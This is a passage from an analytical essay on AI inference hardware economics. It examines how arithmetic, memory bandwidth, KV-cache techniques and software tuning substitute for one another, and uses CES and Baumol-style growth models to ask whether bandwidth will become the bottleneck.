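The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius changed only the storage available to an eight-chip B300 server. According to Nexithon Technologies, they ran V4-Pro with 512 simultaneous coding-agent sessions for eight hours on each setup. Adding shared flash storage for old KV caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold compared with using HBM alone. The share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%.

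Without the flash storage, 60% of the prefill work was recomputing context the system had already processed. Storage therefore replaced arithmetic, so the two can be substitutes when context repeats. A workload with less repeated context would benefit less. Avoiding that recomputation would cut prefill work by a factor of 2.5 at most, which can't explain the full gain. Shorter queues may account for some of the rest. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

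### Software differences can hide the effect

The move from B200 to B300 should be another good test, because 4-bit arithmetic throughput and memory capacity both rose by about 50% while memory bandwidth stayed at 8 TB/s. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares the best results up to July 2026 for V4-Pro with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 100 tokens per second per user, the B300 produced 193 tokens per second per chip and the B200 produced 117, a gain of about 65%. At 75 tokens per second per user, the B300 produced 247 and the B200 produced 255, a loss of 3%.

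The responses to arithmetic would be 1.23 and −0.08, and neither makes sense as an effect of the hardware. The B200 ran Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software and the B300 ran SGLang, an open-source alternative, so the comparison reflects differences in software as much as differences in chips.

Software can have a larger effect than any of the hardware changes here. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, by taekim, reports that Nvidia raised the throughput of GB300 racks on the DeepSeek-R1 model by up to 2.7 times in six months without changing the hardware. The company doubleAI reports in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that its tuned software for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on B200s. It also beat every published GB300 result on up to four chips. That comparison barely tests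 the GB300's main advantage, the links in a 72-chip rack, because four chips hardly use them.

Output per chip also depends on which chips are counted. When separate machines handle prefill and decode, SemiAnalysis' benchmark site divides output by the number of decode chips only. doubleAI calculates that this makes the results look 1.4–2.5 times higher than if all chips were counted. Two groups with the same measurements could therefore disagree about a chip's output by more than the difference between a B300 and a GB300.

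doubleAI's results also support the roofline as an upper limit. Between 64 and 256 simultaneous sessions, its software came within about 10% of the maximum that it calculated from the B200's arithmetic, its bandwidth and the time agents spend waiting for tools. Well-tuned software seems to get close to the limit, while ordinary software can fall so far short that a better chip appears to make no difference.

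Racks of the same type differ less in layout. The GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic of the GB200 rack and about 1.5 times the memory, but the same bandwidth. Converge Digest reports up to 1.5 times lower cost per token for requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, and attributes this to faster 4-bit arithmetic and attention. Bandwidth can't have caused any of the hardware gain, which fits a workload that spends much of its time on prefill. Software improvements also contributed to the lower cost.

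### How the responses compare

| Change | Workload | Input changed | Output | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200, 2024 | Llama 2 70B | Bandwidth × 1.43 (capacity × 1.76) | × 1.44–1.45 | 1.0 | Nvidia benchmark |
| H100 to H200, 2025 | Llama 2 70B | Same | × 1.07–1.14 | 0.2–0.35 | Estimated from benchmarks |
| H100 to H20 | Prefill | Arithmetic × 0.15 | × 0.15 | 1 | Calculated |
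| H100 to H20 | Long-context decode | Arithmetic × 0.15 | × 1.24, from better memory | 0 | Calculated |
| H100 to H800 | DeepSeek-V3 training | Server links × 0.44 | About the same | Near 0 | Two companies' training speeds |
| Network to rack links | DeepSeek-V3 decode | Link bandwidth × 18 | × 4–18 | 0.5–1 | Calculated |
| B300 to GB300 | Agentic inference | Group size × 9 | × 1.9 | 0.29 | Epoch AI model |

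The H200 provides the best measured evidence of complementarity, because the response to the same memory upgrade fell as software improved. The H20 would be a much stronger test if someone timed it against an H100 with the same software at several batch sizes. Under Leontief production, the response would rise sharply from 0 to 1 as the batch grows, while with a σ near ½ it would rise gradually.

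The GB300 result looks like weaker complementarity, but a response of 0.29 at one group size also fits Cobb–Douglas. The memory calculation is the argument against Cobb–Douglas, because the benefit of a larger group shrinks as the weights take up less of each chip.

The H800 is harder to classify because DeepSeek changed the production function. Slower links could have reduced output with the original model and software, but they had little effect after DeepSeek redesigned both.

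## Can software and model design stand in for a scarce input?

Software and model design can often stand in for a scarce input, but most of these substitutions take increasing amounts of other resources for each further saving. Programmers can't add bandwidth to a chip, but they can change W, the operations a model performs per token, and Q, the bytes the chip moves. They usually lower one by raising the other, or by using more memory capacity or more traffic between chips. This makes σ higher than for a fixed program, though probably still below 1.

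### On-chip memory in place of bandwidth

The oldest result about such exchanges concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic. *I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) proved that a device with room for S numbers in its local memory must move at least on the order of n³/√S numbers to multiply two n × n matrices in the ordinary way. It also showed that a simple method achieves this minimum.

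The method computes the result one square block at a time, and each block has sides of √S so that it fills the local memory. For each block, the device reads √S rows of the first matrix and √S columns of the second, which is 2n√S numbers, and performs 2nS operations, or √S operations per number read. The result has n²/S blocks, so the total traffic is 2n³/√S.

Kung (1985), in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, asked what happens if arithmetic speeds up by a factor of α relative to bandwidth. To stay busy, the device must perform α times as many operations per number it moves. That ratio is proportional to √S, where S is the on-chip memory size, so S must grow by a factor of α². An H100 needs 295 operations per byte at 16 bits, or 590 per number, which takes about 0.7 MB of on-chip memory. With four times the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth, it would need 2,360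 operations per number and 11.1 MB, or 4² = 16 times as much memory.

When data movement limits matrix multiplication, speed is proportional to bandwidth × √S, where S is the on-chip memory capacity. This is a Cobb–Douglas formula, so on-chip memory and bandwidth have an elasticity of substitution of 1. More on-chip memory can make up for less bandwidth until the chip reads each matrix only once.

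Local memory is a less effective substitute in other computations. For sorting, Kung found that it must grow from S to S^α, so a device that needs room for 1,000 numbers would need room for a trillion if α = 4. For multiplying a matrix by a single vector, a larger local memory doesn't restore the balance at all, because the device uses each entry of the matrix only once. Decode for a single request uses the model's weights in this way, so on-chip memory helps only if it permanently holds part of the model, as on Groq's chips.

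More memory can also reduce the traffic needed between chips. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) cites a version of the bound for p processors that split one matrix multiplication. Each processor must communicate at least n³/(2√2·p·√S) − S numbers, where S is how many numbers its memory can hold. When the first term is much larger than the second, quadrupling S roughly halves this minimum.

### Computing again instead of storing

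Attention compares every pair of tokens and gives each pair a score. A model does this in many parallel units called heads. With 8,192 tokens, one head produces 67 million scores, which take up 134 MB at 16 bits each. A simple program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back to turn them into proportions, writes the proportions to HBM and reads those back too. These four transfers move 537 MB, although the head's inputs and outputs take up only 8.4 MB if it uses 128 numbers per token.

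**FlashAttention**, a method from 2022, computes a small block of scores at a time in on-chip memory, uses it immediately and discards it, keeping only running totals for each token. If the head's other data also stays on the chip, HBM traffic falls from about 545 MB to 8.4 MB. On an H100, the original traffic takes 0.16 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.035, so the head can run up to 4.7 times as fast. In training, FlashAttention recomputes the scores for the backward pass, which adds about 17% to the arithmetic of attention.

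Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, proved that FlashAttention is already close to the limit. For n tokens and d numbers per token, it moves data in proportion to n²d²/S, where S is the size of on-chip memory. If that memory can hold d² numbers (about 33 KB here), any program that computes ordinary attention must move at least that much data, up to a constant factor. *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) shows the same for the backward pass.

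Once FlashAttention had removed most of the HBM traffic, other parts of the chip became the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, doubled the speed of matrix arithmetic. On-chip memory bandwidth and the units that calculate exponentials, which are needed to compute attention weights, improved less. FlashAttention-4 therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials, which other arithmetic units can calculate.

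Developers can apply the same idea to a whole model during training. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and the program keeps the intermediate results of every tenth layer and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. Memory then holds about 20 layers' worth of results at a time instead of 100. Running the forward pass twice raises the arithmetic by one third, from six operations per weight and token to eight.

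Approximate recomputation can take much less compute than exact recomputation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a cache of recent tokens that took up nearly half of the stored KV cache in V4. Rebuilding it exactly requires processing 128 tokens for every layer involved. DeepSeek now rebuilds it from the last 128 tokens alone and reports a negligible loss of quality.

### Drafting tokens in advance

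**Speculative decoding** uses arithmetic to save memory bandwidth. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and then adds one of its own.

If it accepts each draft with probability a, provided it accepted the ones before, a pass with k drafts yields 1 + a + a² + … + a^k tokens on average. The table uses a = 0.8 and leaves out the cost of drafting:

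| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Weight reads per token | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 0.27 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.22 | 2.41 |
| No limit | 5 | 0.20 | No limit |

The first draft token cuts weight reads by 44% and increases arithmetic by 11%. Going from five draft tokens to ten cuts the remaining weight reads by only 19% and increases arithmetic by 48%.

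Drafting five tokens at a time could raise the 8-billion-weight model's speed on an H100 from 209 to about 770 tokens per second for a single user. With 590 users, arithmetic already limits throughput, so the same drafting would cut total output by almost 40%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also drafts five tokens at a time, and its scheduler sets how many to check based on how busy the machine is and how likely each token is to be right.

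Mixture-of-experts models complicate this, because each drafted token may need different experts. If V4-Pro's tokens choose their experts independently, checking five drafts for a single request means reading 5.8 times as many experts for 3.7 times as many tokens, so expert traffic per token rises. Output on the GB200 rack would still be nearly three times as fast, because the tokens share the communication delay. At 256 requests, the rack reads almost every expert anyway, so drafts add very little weight traffic.

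### More weights, each used less often

A mixture-of-experts model uses memory capacity and interconnect to save arithmetic. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token, so a dense model of the same size would need about 33 times as much arithmetic for its weights. That overstates the saving, because a dense model could probably match V4-Pro's quality with fewer than 1.6 trillion weights. In exchange, V4-Pro takes up about 800 GB of memory, while a dense model with 49 billion 4-bit weights would take up 25 GB. V4-Pro also uses interconnect when tokens have to travel to experts on other chips.

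DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further with a component called Engram, a set of tables with 196 billion weights. The model looks up the last two, three and four tokens in these tables and retrieves only a few entries. The tokens alone determine which entries are needed, so the machine can fetch them early and keep the 196 GB of tables in ordinary main memory instead of HBM. Engram's dimensions imply only about 12 KB of traffic per token, so a 50 GB/s link could supply about 4 million tokens per second.

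This works only for weights that the model can look up from the text alone. The choice of an ordinary expert depends on the results of earlier layers, so the machine can't select one as early.

### Fewer bits per number

Lower precision can reduce the need for all four inputs, because numbers stored in fewer bits take less space and less time to move, and chips can usually multiply them faster. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores each number in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers (Nvidia, 2026). That averages 4.5 bits per number, so a 16-bit format takes about 3.5 times as much space and an 8-bit format about 1.8 times as much.

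Storing numbers in 4 bits can reduce accuracy, because a 4-bit number can have at most 16 different values. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work with 4-bit numbers in its main KV cache, but kept 8 bits for the cache of recent tokens, which was more sensitive to rounding. The smaller format doesn't speed up the arithmetic on the cached numbers, because the chip converts them back to a larger format before using them.

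### Smaller KV caches

In early language models, every attention head stored its own keys and values. With **grouped-query attention**, several heads share one set. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads but only eight sets, so the keys and values for 8,000 tokens take up 1.05 GB instead of 4.2 GB. **Latent attention** stores one shorter list of numbers for all the heads, but needs extra arithmetic during decode.

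DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also merges tokens and shares caches between layers. Its long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, which we can derive from the design:

- Each entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, plus scale factors, for a total of 288 bytes. A search key takes up another 68 bytes, making 356.
- Only four of the 40 layers create their own entries. Three of them merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps one entry per token, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token.
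- 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

DeepSeek reports that this is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's cache and 1/437 the size of its first model's, which implies that the first model needed about 389 KB per token. An 88,000-token request would have needed 34 GB in the first model's format and now needs 78 MB, plus a small fixed amount for recent tokens.

The smaller cache didn't require more arithmetic. The operations needed to write one token increase by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. But the model has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash. At half a byte per weight, the extra weights take up 134 GB, so the smaller cache reduces total memory use only when a machine holds more than about 50 million tokens of context.

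### Cheaper memory for idle caches

AI agents often wait for tools to finish, leaving their KV caches idle in HBM. Operators can move an idle cache to the ordinary memory attached to the server's CPU. Nvidia's newest design offers up to 1.5 TB of this memory per CPU, with a 1.8 TB/s link to the Rubin chip. The link has about a tenth of the bandwidth of Rubin's HBM, which is too slow for caches in constant use but fast enough to bring one back occasionally.

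A system that doesn't keep the cache must recompute it, which takes far longer than loading it. V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens is 4.9 GB, which loads in about 3 milliseconds at the link's full speed. Recomputing it takes a 72-chip GB200 rack about 590 milliseconds, or 42 seconds of one chip's time.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, present a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions. They report that moving DeepSeek-V4's caches to CPU memory raised output by 82% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted in HBM. Their measurements also show how CPU memory can make up for missing HBM:

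| Server | Simultaneous sessions | Cached tokens that fit in HBM | Context found in HBM | Context found in CPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 196 | 22 million | 73% | Nearly 20% |
| B300 | 384 | 43 million | 91% | 1.4% |

The B200 server recomputed about the same small share of its context as the B300 server, but with half as many sessions. On the H200, which has less HBM than the B200 or B300, heavy use of CPU memory made delays unreasonably long as the number of users grew. CPU memory also has to be larger than the HBM it supports, because most software copies every cache into both. Quilici and colleagues therefore recommend 1.5 to 3 times as much CPU memory as HBM cache space.

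### From fixed recipes to a flexible choice

For a given model and draft length, each of these techniques uses a fixed number of operations and bytes per token. In a 1955 model by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, every plant also uses its inputs in fixed proportions, but the proportions differ between plants. He showed that if the plants' input needs follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extreme cases, the industry as a whole has a Cobb–Douglas production function, which lets one input substitute for another.

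*The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Charles Jones, 2005) applies a similar idea to a firm that chooses among the recipes it has discovered. In the short run the firm keeps its current recipe, so σ is low. In the long run it can switch, and σ rises to 1 if the recipes' efficiencies in using the two inputs follow independent Pareto distributions.

To see why, suppose a recipe yields a tokens per unit of arithmetic and b tokens per unit of bandwidth, so that output is Y = min(a·F, b·M). The best recipe leaves neither input idle, so a = Y/F and b = Y/M. The result then depends on which combinations of a and b are available:

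| Best available recipes | Output | σ |
|---|---|---|
| a^s · b^(1−s) = c | c · F^s · M^(1−s) | 1 |
| a^w + b^w = c^w | c · (F^(−w) + M^(−w))^(−1/w) | 1/(1 + w) |

Here c, s and w are constants, with s between 0 and 1 and w above 0. In the first row, engineers can keep saving bandwidth by accepting more arithmetic, at a constant percentage rate. In the second row, b can never exceed c, so each token needs at least 1/c units of bandwidth however much arithmetic engineers use. A minimum like this keeps σ below 1.

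*A New Class of Production Functions* (Growiec, 2006) generalises Jones's model by letting a recipe's efficiency in one input depend on its efficiency in the other. The resulting class includes both Cobb–Douglas and CES functions, so a long-run elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 is a special case that requires the two efficiencies to be independent.

Speculative decoding offers a real set of recipes. Suppose a buyer can choose both the hardware and the number of drafts, with a = 0.8 as before. If bandwidth becomes about 2.7 times as expensive relative to arithmetic, the cheapest choice shifts from one draft to two, and the buyer needs a third less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. This implies a σ of about 0.4, compared with 0 for a fixed draft length and perfect overlap. Other techniques should raise σ further, but speculative decoding can't cut weight reads by more than a factor of five,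 however many drafts the buyer chooses.

### Which savings can engineers repeat?

Some savings come from removing waste, and engineers can remove the same waste only once. For example, in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) reworked the already well-tuned FlashAttention-4 for the B200 and made it 7.3% faster on average. One of the four kinds of calculation they tested became slightly slower.

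Overlapping communication with arithmetic has a similar limit. It can at most double the speed, and only if the two take equally long. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its method sped up general inference by a factor of 1.50–1.73, and by up to 1.96 when fast responses mattered most. DeepSeek also found that running arithmetic, memory and links at full load together can make a chip slow down to stay within its power limit.

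Many recent gains on agentic workloads also come from removing waste. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang that raised output by 27% by no longer recompiling code for each new context length. Such changes can alter how chips rank. AMD's MI355X roughly matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until an update on 21 August 2026 put the B200 ahead.

In the clearest recent case of software closing a gap between chips, tuned B200s outperformed published GB300 setups in doubleAI's own tests in November 2026. Even with a single agent, the tuned B200s ran 31% faster than the best published B200 setup. But once output reaches the hardware's estimated maximum, as it did with 64 sessions, only a different model or better hardware can raise it further. Similar tuning might also restore the GB300's lead.

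Precision can keep falling for a while, but only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Mixture-of-experts models can use a smaller share of their weights for each token, but they then need more memory or do less arithmetic per answer.

KV cache compression is the best evidence that engineers can repeatedly reduce the need for memory. DeepSeek shrank its cache 437-fold in under three years, while the memory on Nvidia's leading chips grew less than fourfold, from 80 GB to 288 GB. The cache reduction came from a series of new designs, so it resembles faster growth in memory more than substituting other inputs for memory with existing methods. But users also moved to longer contexts, which took up some of the saving. Half the requests in the AgentX runs of DeepSeek-V4 had more than 88,000 tokens of input. Compressing the cache also doesn't reduce the traffic from weights, which makes up more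 of the total as caches shrink.

Before final training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performs roughly as well as V4-Pro with about a third of the total weights, partly because its training data is better. Progress of this kind reduces the need for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity together, so it can raise output quickly without making it easier to substitute one input for another.

A long-run σ of 1 would require techniques that can keep substituting one input for another on equally good terms. Speculative decoding clearly can't, and most of the other techniques also need some minimum amount of the scarce input, so σ is probably below 1 even when engineers can change the software and the model. The main reason for doubt is the history of KV caches, since new designs can keep lowering that minimum for years before progress slows.

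| Technique | Input spent | Input saved | Size of saving | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices in blocks | On-chip memory | Bandwidth | Half the traffic for 4 times the memory | No help if each weight is used once |
| FlashAttention | 17% more attention arithmetic in training | Bandwidth, capacity | 65 times less traffic in the example | Already near the proven minimum |
| Recomputing layers in training | A third more arithmetic | Capacity | 5-fold for 100 layers | Some results must stay in memory |
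| Speculative decoding, 5 drafts | 63% more arithmetic | Bandwidth, delay | 3.7 times fewer weight reads | 5-fold at most if a = 0.8; harmful when arithmetic is the limit |
| Mixture of experts (V4-Pro) | Capacity, interconnect | Arithmetic | Up to 33-fold | Memory for all the experts; uneven loads |
| 4-bit numbers | Some accuracy | All four inputs | 3.5-fold in size compared with 16 bits | Few bits left to remove |
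| KV cache compression | Extra arithmetic in some designs | Capacity, bandwidth | 437-fold across DeepSeek's models | Weights still need memory and bandwidth |
| Idle caches in CPU memory | Link bandwidth | HBM capacity, prefill arithmetic | 82% more output in one test | Too slow for caches in constant use |
| Overlapping communication and arithmetic | Power | Waiting time | 1.50–1.73-fold | 2-fold for two activities |

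## When does the slowest-improving input set the growth rate?

If the inputs are complements and their proportions keep drifting apart, the slowest-improving one eventually sets the growth rate. This can happen immediately or take more than a century, depending mainly on σ. Economists worked out this reasoning for whole economies, starting with a paper on why city budgets kept rising.

### A progressive and a stagnant sector

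*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides an economy into two sectors. In the progressive sector, such as manufacturing, output per hour of work grows at a steady rate r. In the stagnant sector, it stays the same because the work is itself what the customer pays for. For example, performing a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, regardless of technology.

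Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors rise together. If they rise as fast as productivity in the factories, the cost of a manufactured good stays constant and the cost of a concert rises without limit. If people spend a fixed proportion of their money on each, the number of concerts per manufactured good falls towards zero. If they insist on a fixed number of concerts per good, more and more of the workforce has to move into the stagnant sector, and the economy's growth rate falls to

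r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

after t years, where K is the initial ratio of stagnant to progressive workers. With r at 4% and half the workforce in each sector, growth starts at 2% a year and falls to 1.1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 50. This is the Baumol effect at its most extreme, because one sector doesn't improve at all.

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, agree that labour moves towards the slow sectors, but they dispute that growth must fall to zero. Their model has steady aggregate growth, which they attribute to including capital. Their choice to value all output in manufactured goods also matters, because a concert then counts for more as it becomes more expensive. Delivered capacity is a count of tokens, which is closer to Baumol's measure, and its growth can slow even when growth in the value of the hardware doesn't.

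In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the argument to an economy with many tasks, combined by a CES function with σ below 1. They call the slow tasks "weak links". Even a superintelligence that made most tasks infinitely productive couldn't raise output without limit if the remaining tasks were essential and hard to improve. Their example of a fast task is computing. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants, which face physical limits on their efficiency, improved only modestly. Jones makes the same point in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive.

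Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if computing and the rest of the economy were complements, though the share had risen during the late 1990s.

### What carries over to a computer

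The same mathematics applies when the inputs are arithmetic and memory bandwidth instead of workers or sectors, and the output is tokens. But a computer differs from Baumol's economy in ways that affect the conclusion.

The slow input in a computer still improves, so if bandwidth grows by 18% a year, performance growth tends towards 18% rather than zero. Baumol had reason to expect his stagnant sector to keep lagging, since he defined it by the nature of its work, but no similar principle keeps bandwidth behind arithmetic. Engineers can add stacks of HBM or widen the connection to them, so bandwidth's lag depends on engineering and prices.

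Unlike workers, who can move from a factory to an orchestra, a finished chip's arithmetic units can't be turned into memory channels. An input's share can therefore mean either its share of cost or its output elasticity, which is the "response" used earlier to compare chips. The growth rule uses output elasticities, which equal cost shares only if the buyer has chosen the cheapest proportions.

### The growth rule

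Suppose arithmetic X₁ grows at rate g₁ and bandwidth X₂ at the slower rate g₂. Over a short period, each input adds its own growth times its output elasticity s, so output grows at

g = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂

With constant returns to scale, s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, and g is a weighted average of the two growth rates. For the CES function from the first section, differentiating output gives

s₂/s₁ = (b/a) · (X₂/X₁)^ρ

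Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the ratio of the slow input's share to the fast one's changes at the rate

((1 − σ)/σ) · (g₁ − g₂)

If σ is below 1, this is positive, so the slow input's share rises towards 100% and output growth falls towards g₂. If σ equals 1, the shares don't change and growth stays at the same average. If σ is above 1, the fast input's share rises towards 100% and growth rises towards g₁.

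When σ = ½, each input's share is its share of the total time. Suppose a chip that doesn't overlap its work spends 5 milliseconds per token on arithmetic and 5 on memory reads. A year later, arithmetic is 35% faster and memory 18% faster, so the times are 3.7 and 4.2 milliseconds. Output has risen by 26%, and memory's share of the time has gone from 50% to 53%. After ten years the times are 0.25 and 0.92 milliseconds, memory takes up 79% of the total, and output is then growing by only 22% a year.

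Under Leontief production, output grows at the rate of whichever input binds, so growth slows suddenly when the slow input begins to bind. If the same chip overlapped its work perfectly and started with twice the bandwidth it needed, its output would grow by 35% a year for about five years, then by 18% a year.

With more than two inputs, output growth is still the share-weighted average of the inputs' growth rates. If σ is below 1, an input gains share whenever it grows more slowly than output. For example, if three inputs start with equal shares and grow at 40%, 20% and 10%, output first grows at about 23%, so both slower inputs gain share. Once output growth falls below 20%, the middle input starts losing share too. A component that looks like the emerging bottleneck may therefore be only a temporary one.

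The same production function also limits how much the fast input can ever add. Jones and Tonetti show that making an input with share s infinitely productive, with everything else fixed, multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ = ½, the exponent is 1 and the result is Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up. The forum post *Humans are the universal economic bottleneck* draws the same parallel between programs and economies. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if σ were ½, making software infinitely productive would raise US GDP by about 2%, which is also software's share of output.

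### How long the drift takes

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and uses two pairs of historical growth rates. In the first pair, arithmetic doubles every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1, or about 35% and 18% a year. In the second, they grow 3.0-fold and 1.6-fold every two years. The table shows how long bandwidth's share takes to rise from 50% to 90%. Over that time, the ratio of bandwidth's share to arithmetic's rises from 1 to 9, so the time is ln 9 divided by the rate at which that ratio grows.

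| σ | Years to reach 90%, first pair | Years to reach 90%, second pair | Output after ten years, first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At once | At once | 5.4 times |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 6.4 times |
| 0.5 | 17 | 7.0 | 8.6 times |
| 0.8 | 66 | 28 | 10.0 times |
| 0.9 | 149 | 63 | 10.3 times |
| 1 | Never | Never | 10.5 times |

For a fixed program on a single chip, where σ is between 0 and ½, the drift could take anywhere from no time to 17 years at the first pair of rates. Seventeen years is about eight chip generations if a new one arrives every two years. With σ at 0.8 or 0.9, bandwidth would still eventually become the bottleneck, but a planner could ignore this for decades. After ten years, output would be within about 5% of the Cobb–Douglas result.

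The starting share matters as much as σ. If bandwidth began with a share of 10% instead of 50%, it would take another 17 years to reach 50% at σ = ½, and until then output would grow at a rate closer to that of arithmetic. Bandwidth's starting share is low for bulk prefill and high for decode for a few hundred users, so two people who agree on the growth rates and σ could still disagree about the next decade if they have different workloads in mind.

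### The conditions behind the conclusion

The weighted-average rule holds for any smooth production function with constant returns. The stronger conclusion, that growth settles at the rate of the slowest input, also needs these conditions:

- **A fixed workload.** Users keep asking for the same kind of work.
- **A fixed technique.** The software needs the same number of operations and bytes to do it.
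- **No shift of spending.** Buyers don't put more of their budget into the slow input.
- **A lag that persists.** The slow input stays the slow one.

Suppose a machine overlaps arithmetic and data transfer perfectly and has just enough arithmetic and bandwidth today. At the first pair of rates, it has 20.4 times the arithmetic after ten years but only 5.4 times the bandwidth, so its output rises 5.4-fold.

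| What changes | Output after ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4 times |
| Each token needs 10% more bytes every year | 2.1 times |
| Software starts drafting five tokens at a time | 12.5 times |
| Buyers rebalance a fixed budget | 8.6 times |
| The two growth rates swap after five years | 10.5 times |
| Bandwidth quadruples at the end of year ten | 20.4 times |

In the second row, the workload is no longer fixed. Longer contexts, for example, can raise the number of bytes a model reads per token. Output then grows by under 8% a year, more slowly than either input, so even the slowest input's growth rate isn't a lower bound on output growth.

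A workload can also move in the other direction. Suppose each token still needs the same number of bytes, but users want models that perform 14% more operations per token every year. The machine then uses all its arithmetic capacity and bandwidth. The token count still rises only 5.4-fold, but each token gets nearly four times as much computation and is presumably worth more. Whether bandwidth has held back progress therefore depends on whether we measure progress in tokens or operations.

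Estimates of substitutability in AI research also depend on how the inputs are defined. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers' work at AI firms. Counting compute directly gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Counting it by the number of frontier-scale experiments it allows gives an estimate of −0.10 for the same firms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes the two strong complements.

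Customers may also drop work that relies heavily on the slowest-improving input. In Baumol's account, hand-made furniture and fine pottery became luxuries with a small market as their costs rose. The same could happen to very fast answers for single users if latency keeps lagging. Average growth across all workloads would then appear faster, even though those answers had stayed expensive.

### Changing the technique

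Drafting five tokens at a time, with the 80% acceptance rate assumed earlier, gives 3.7 tokens per read of the weights but needs 63% more arithmetic per token. After ten years, our machine would have enough bandwidth for 20 times the original output but only enough arithmetic for 12.5 times, so arithmetic, the faster-improving input, would be the limit. Bandwidth would become the limit again after about 13.5 years, so a single technique could postpone the bandwidth limit for most of that time. The calculation leaves out the resources needed for drafting and the traffic from KV caches, both of which would shorten the delay.

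Jones and Tonetti find a much larger effect of this kind in economic history. In their model, workers or machines can perform each task, and automation moves tasks from workers to machines. For US private business, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines and workers had still improved as they actually did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The slow-improving tasks would have taken almost all of the income, so the improvement in machines would have added very little to overall growth.

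That number is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks were automated in each decade, and if the true rate of automation was half as high, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1. They also assume σ is 0.3, and with 0.1 the lost growth falls to 57%. But the mechanism is plausible for hardware too. If engineers keep finding ways to move work from bandwidth to arithmetic, growth can stay above bandwidth's growth rate even though σ is below 1 for any given technique.

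This can continue as long as people keep finding such techniques. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, a constant fraction of the remaining manual tasks is automated every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and the machines' share of income levels off at about a third, even though they end up doing nearly all the tasks. The equivalent for our machine would be cutting bytes per token by about 12% every year without adding arithmetic. Output could then keep up with arithmetic indefinitely.

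### Shifting the budget

The drift times above assume that growth trends alone set the proportions of the hardware. A buyer who can choose the proportions will spend more on whatever has become scarce. If prices fall in line with technical progress, the share ratio then grows at the slower rate

(1 − σ) · (g₁ − g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are now the growth rates of what a dollar buys. This is the rule that Ngai and Pissarides derive for sectors of an economy. The shares drift more slowly because the buyer lets the quantities of the two inputs grow apart at only σ times the difference in their growth rates.

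Even with σ = 0, a buyer who starts by spending equally on both inputs and then rebalances doesn't meet an abrupt limit. Bandwidth's share of the budget rises gradually, to 79% after ten years and 90% after 17. Output per dollar rises 8.6-fold in ten years, compared with 5.4-fold without rebalancing. These results are the same as for σ = ½ with the proportions left to drift. Rebalancing lengthens the drift by the same amount whatever σ is, about 17 years for the first pair of growth rates and 7 for the second.

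Rebalancing therefore delays the slowdown, but on a fixed budget, growth still tends towards the rate at which bandwidth gets cheaper. A growing budget can raise the growth of both inputs, but part of that growth then comes from spending more rather than from better hardware.

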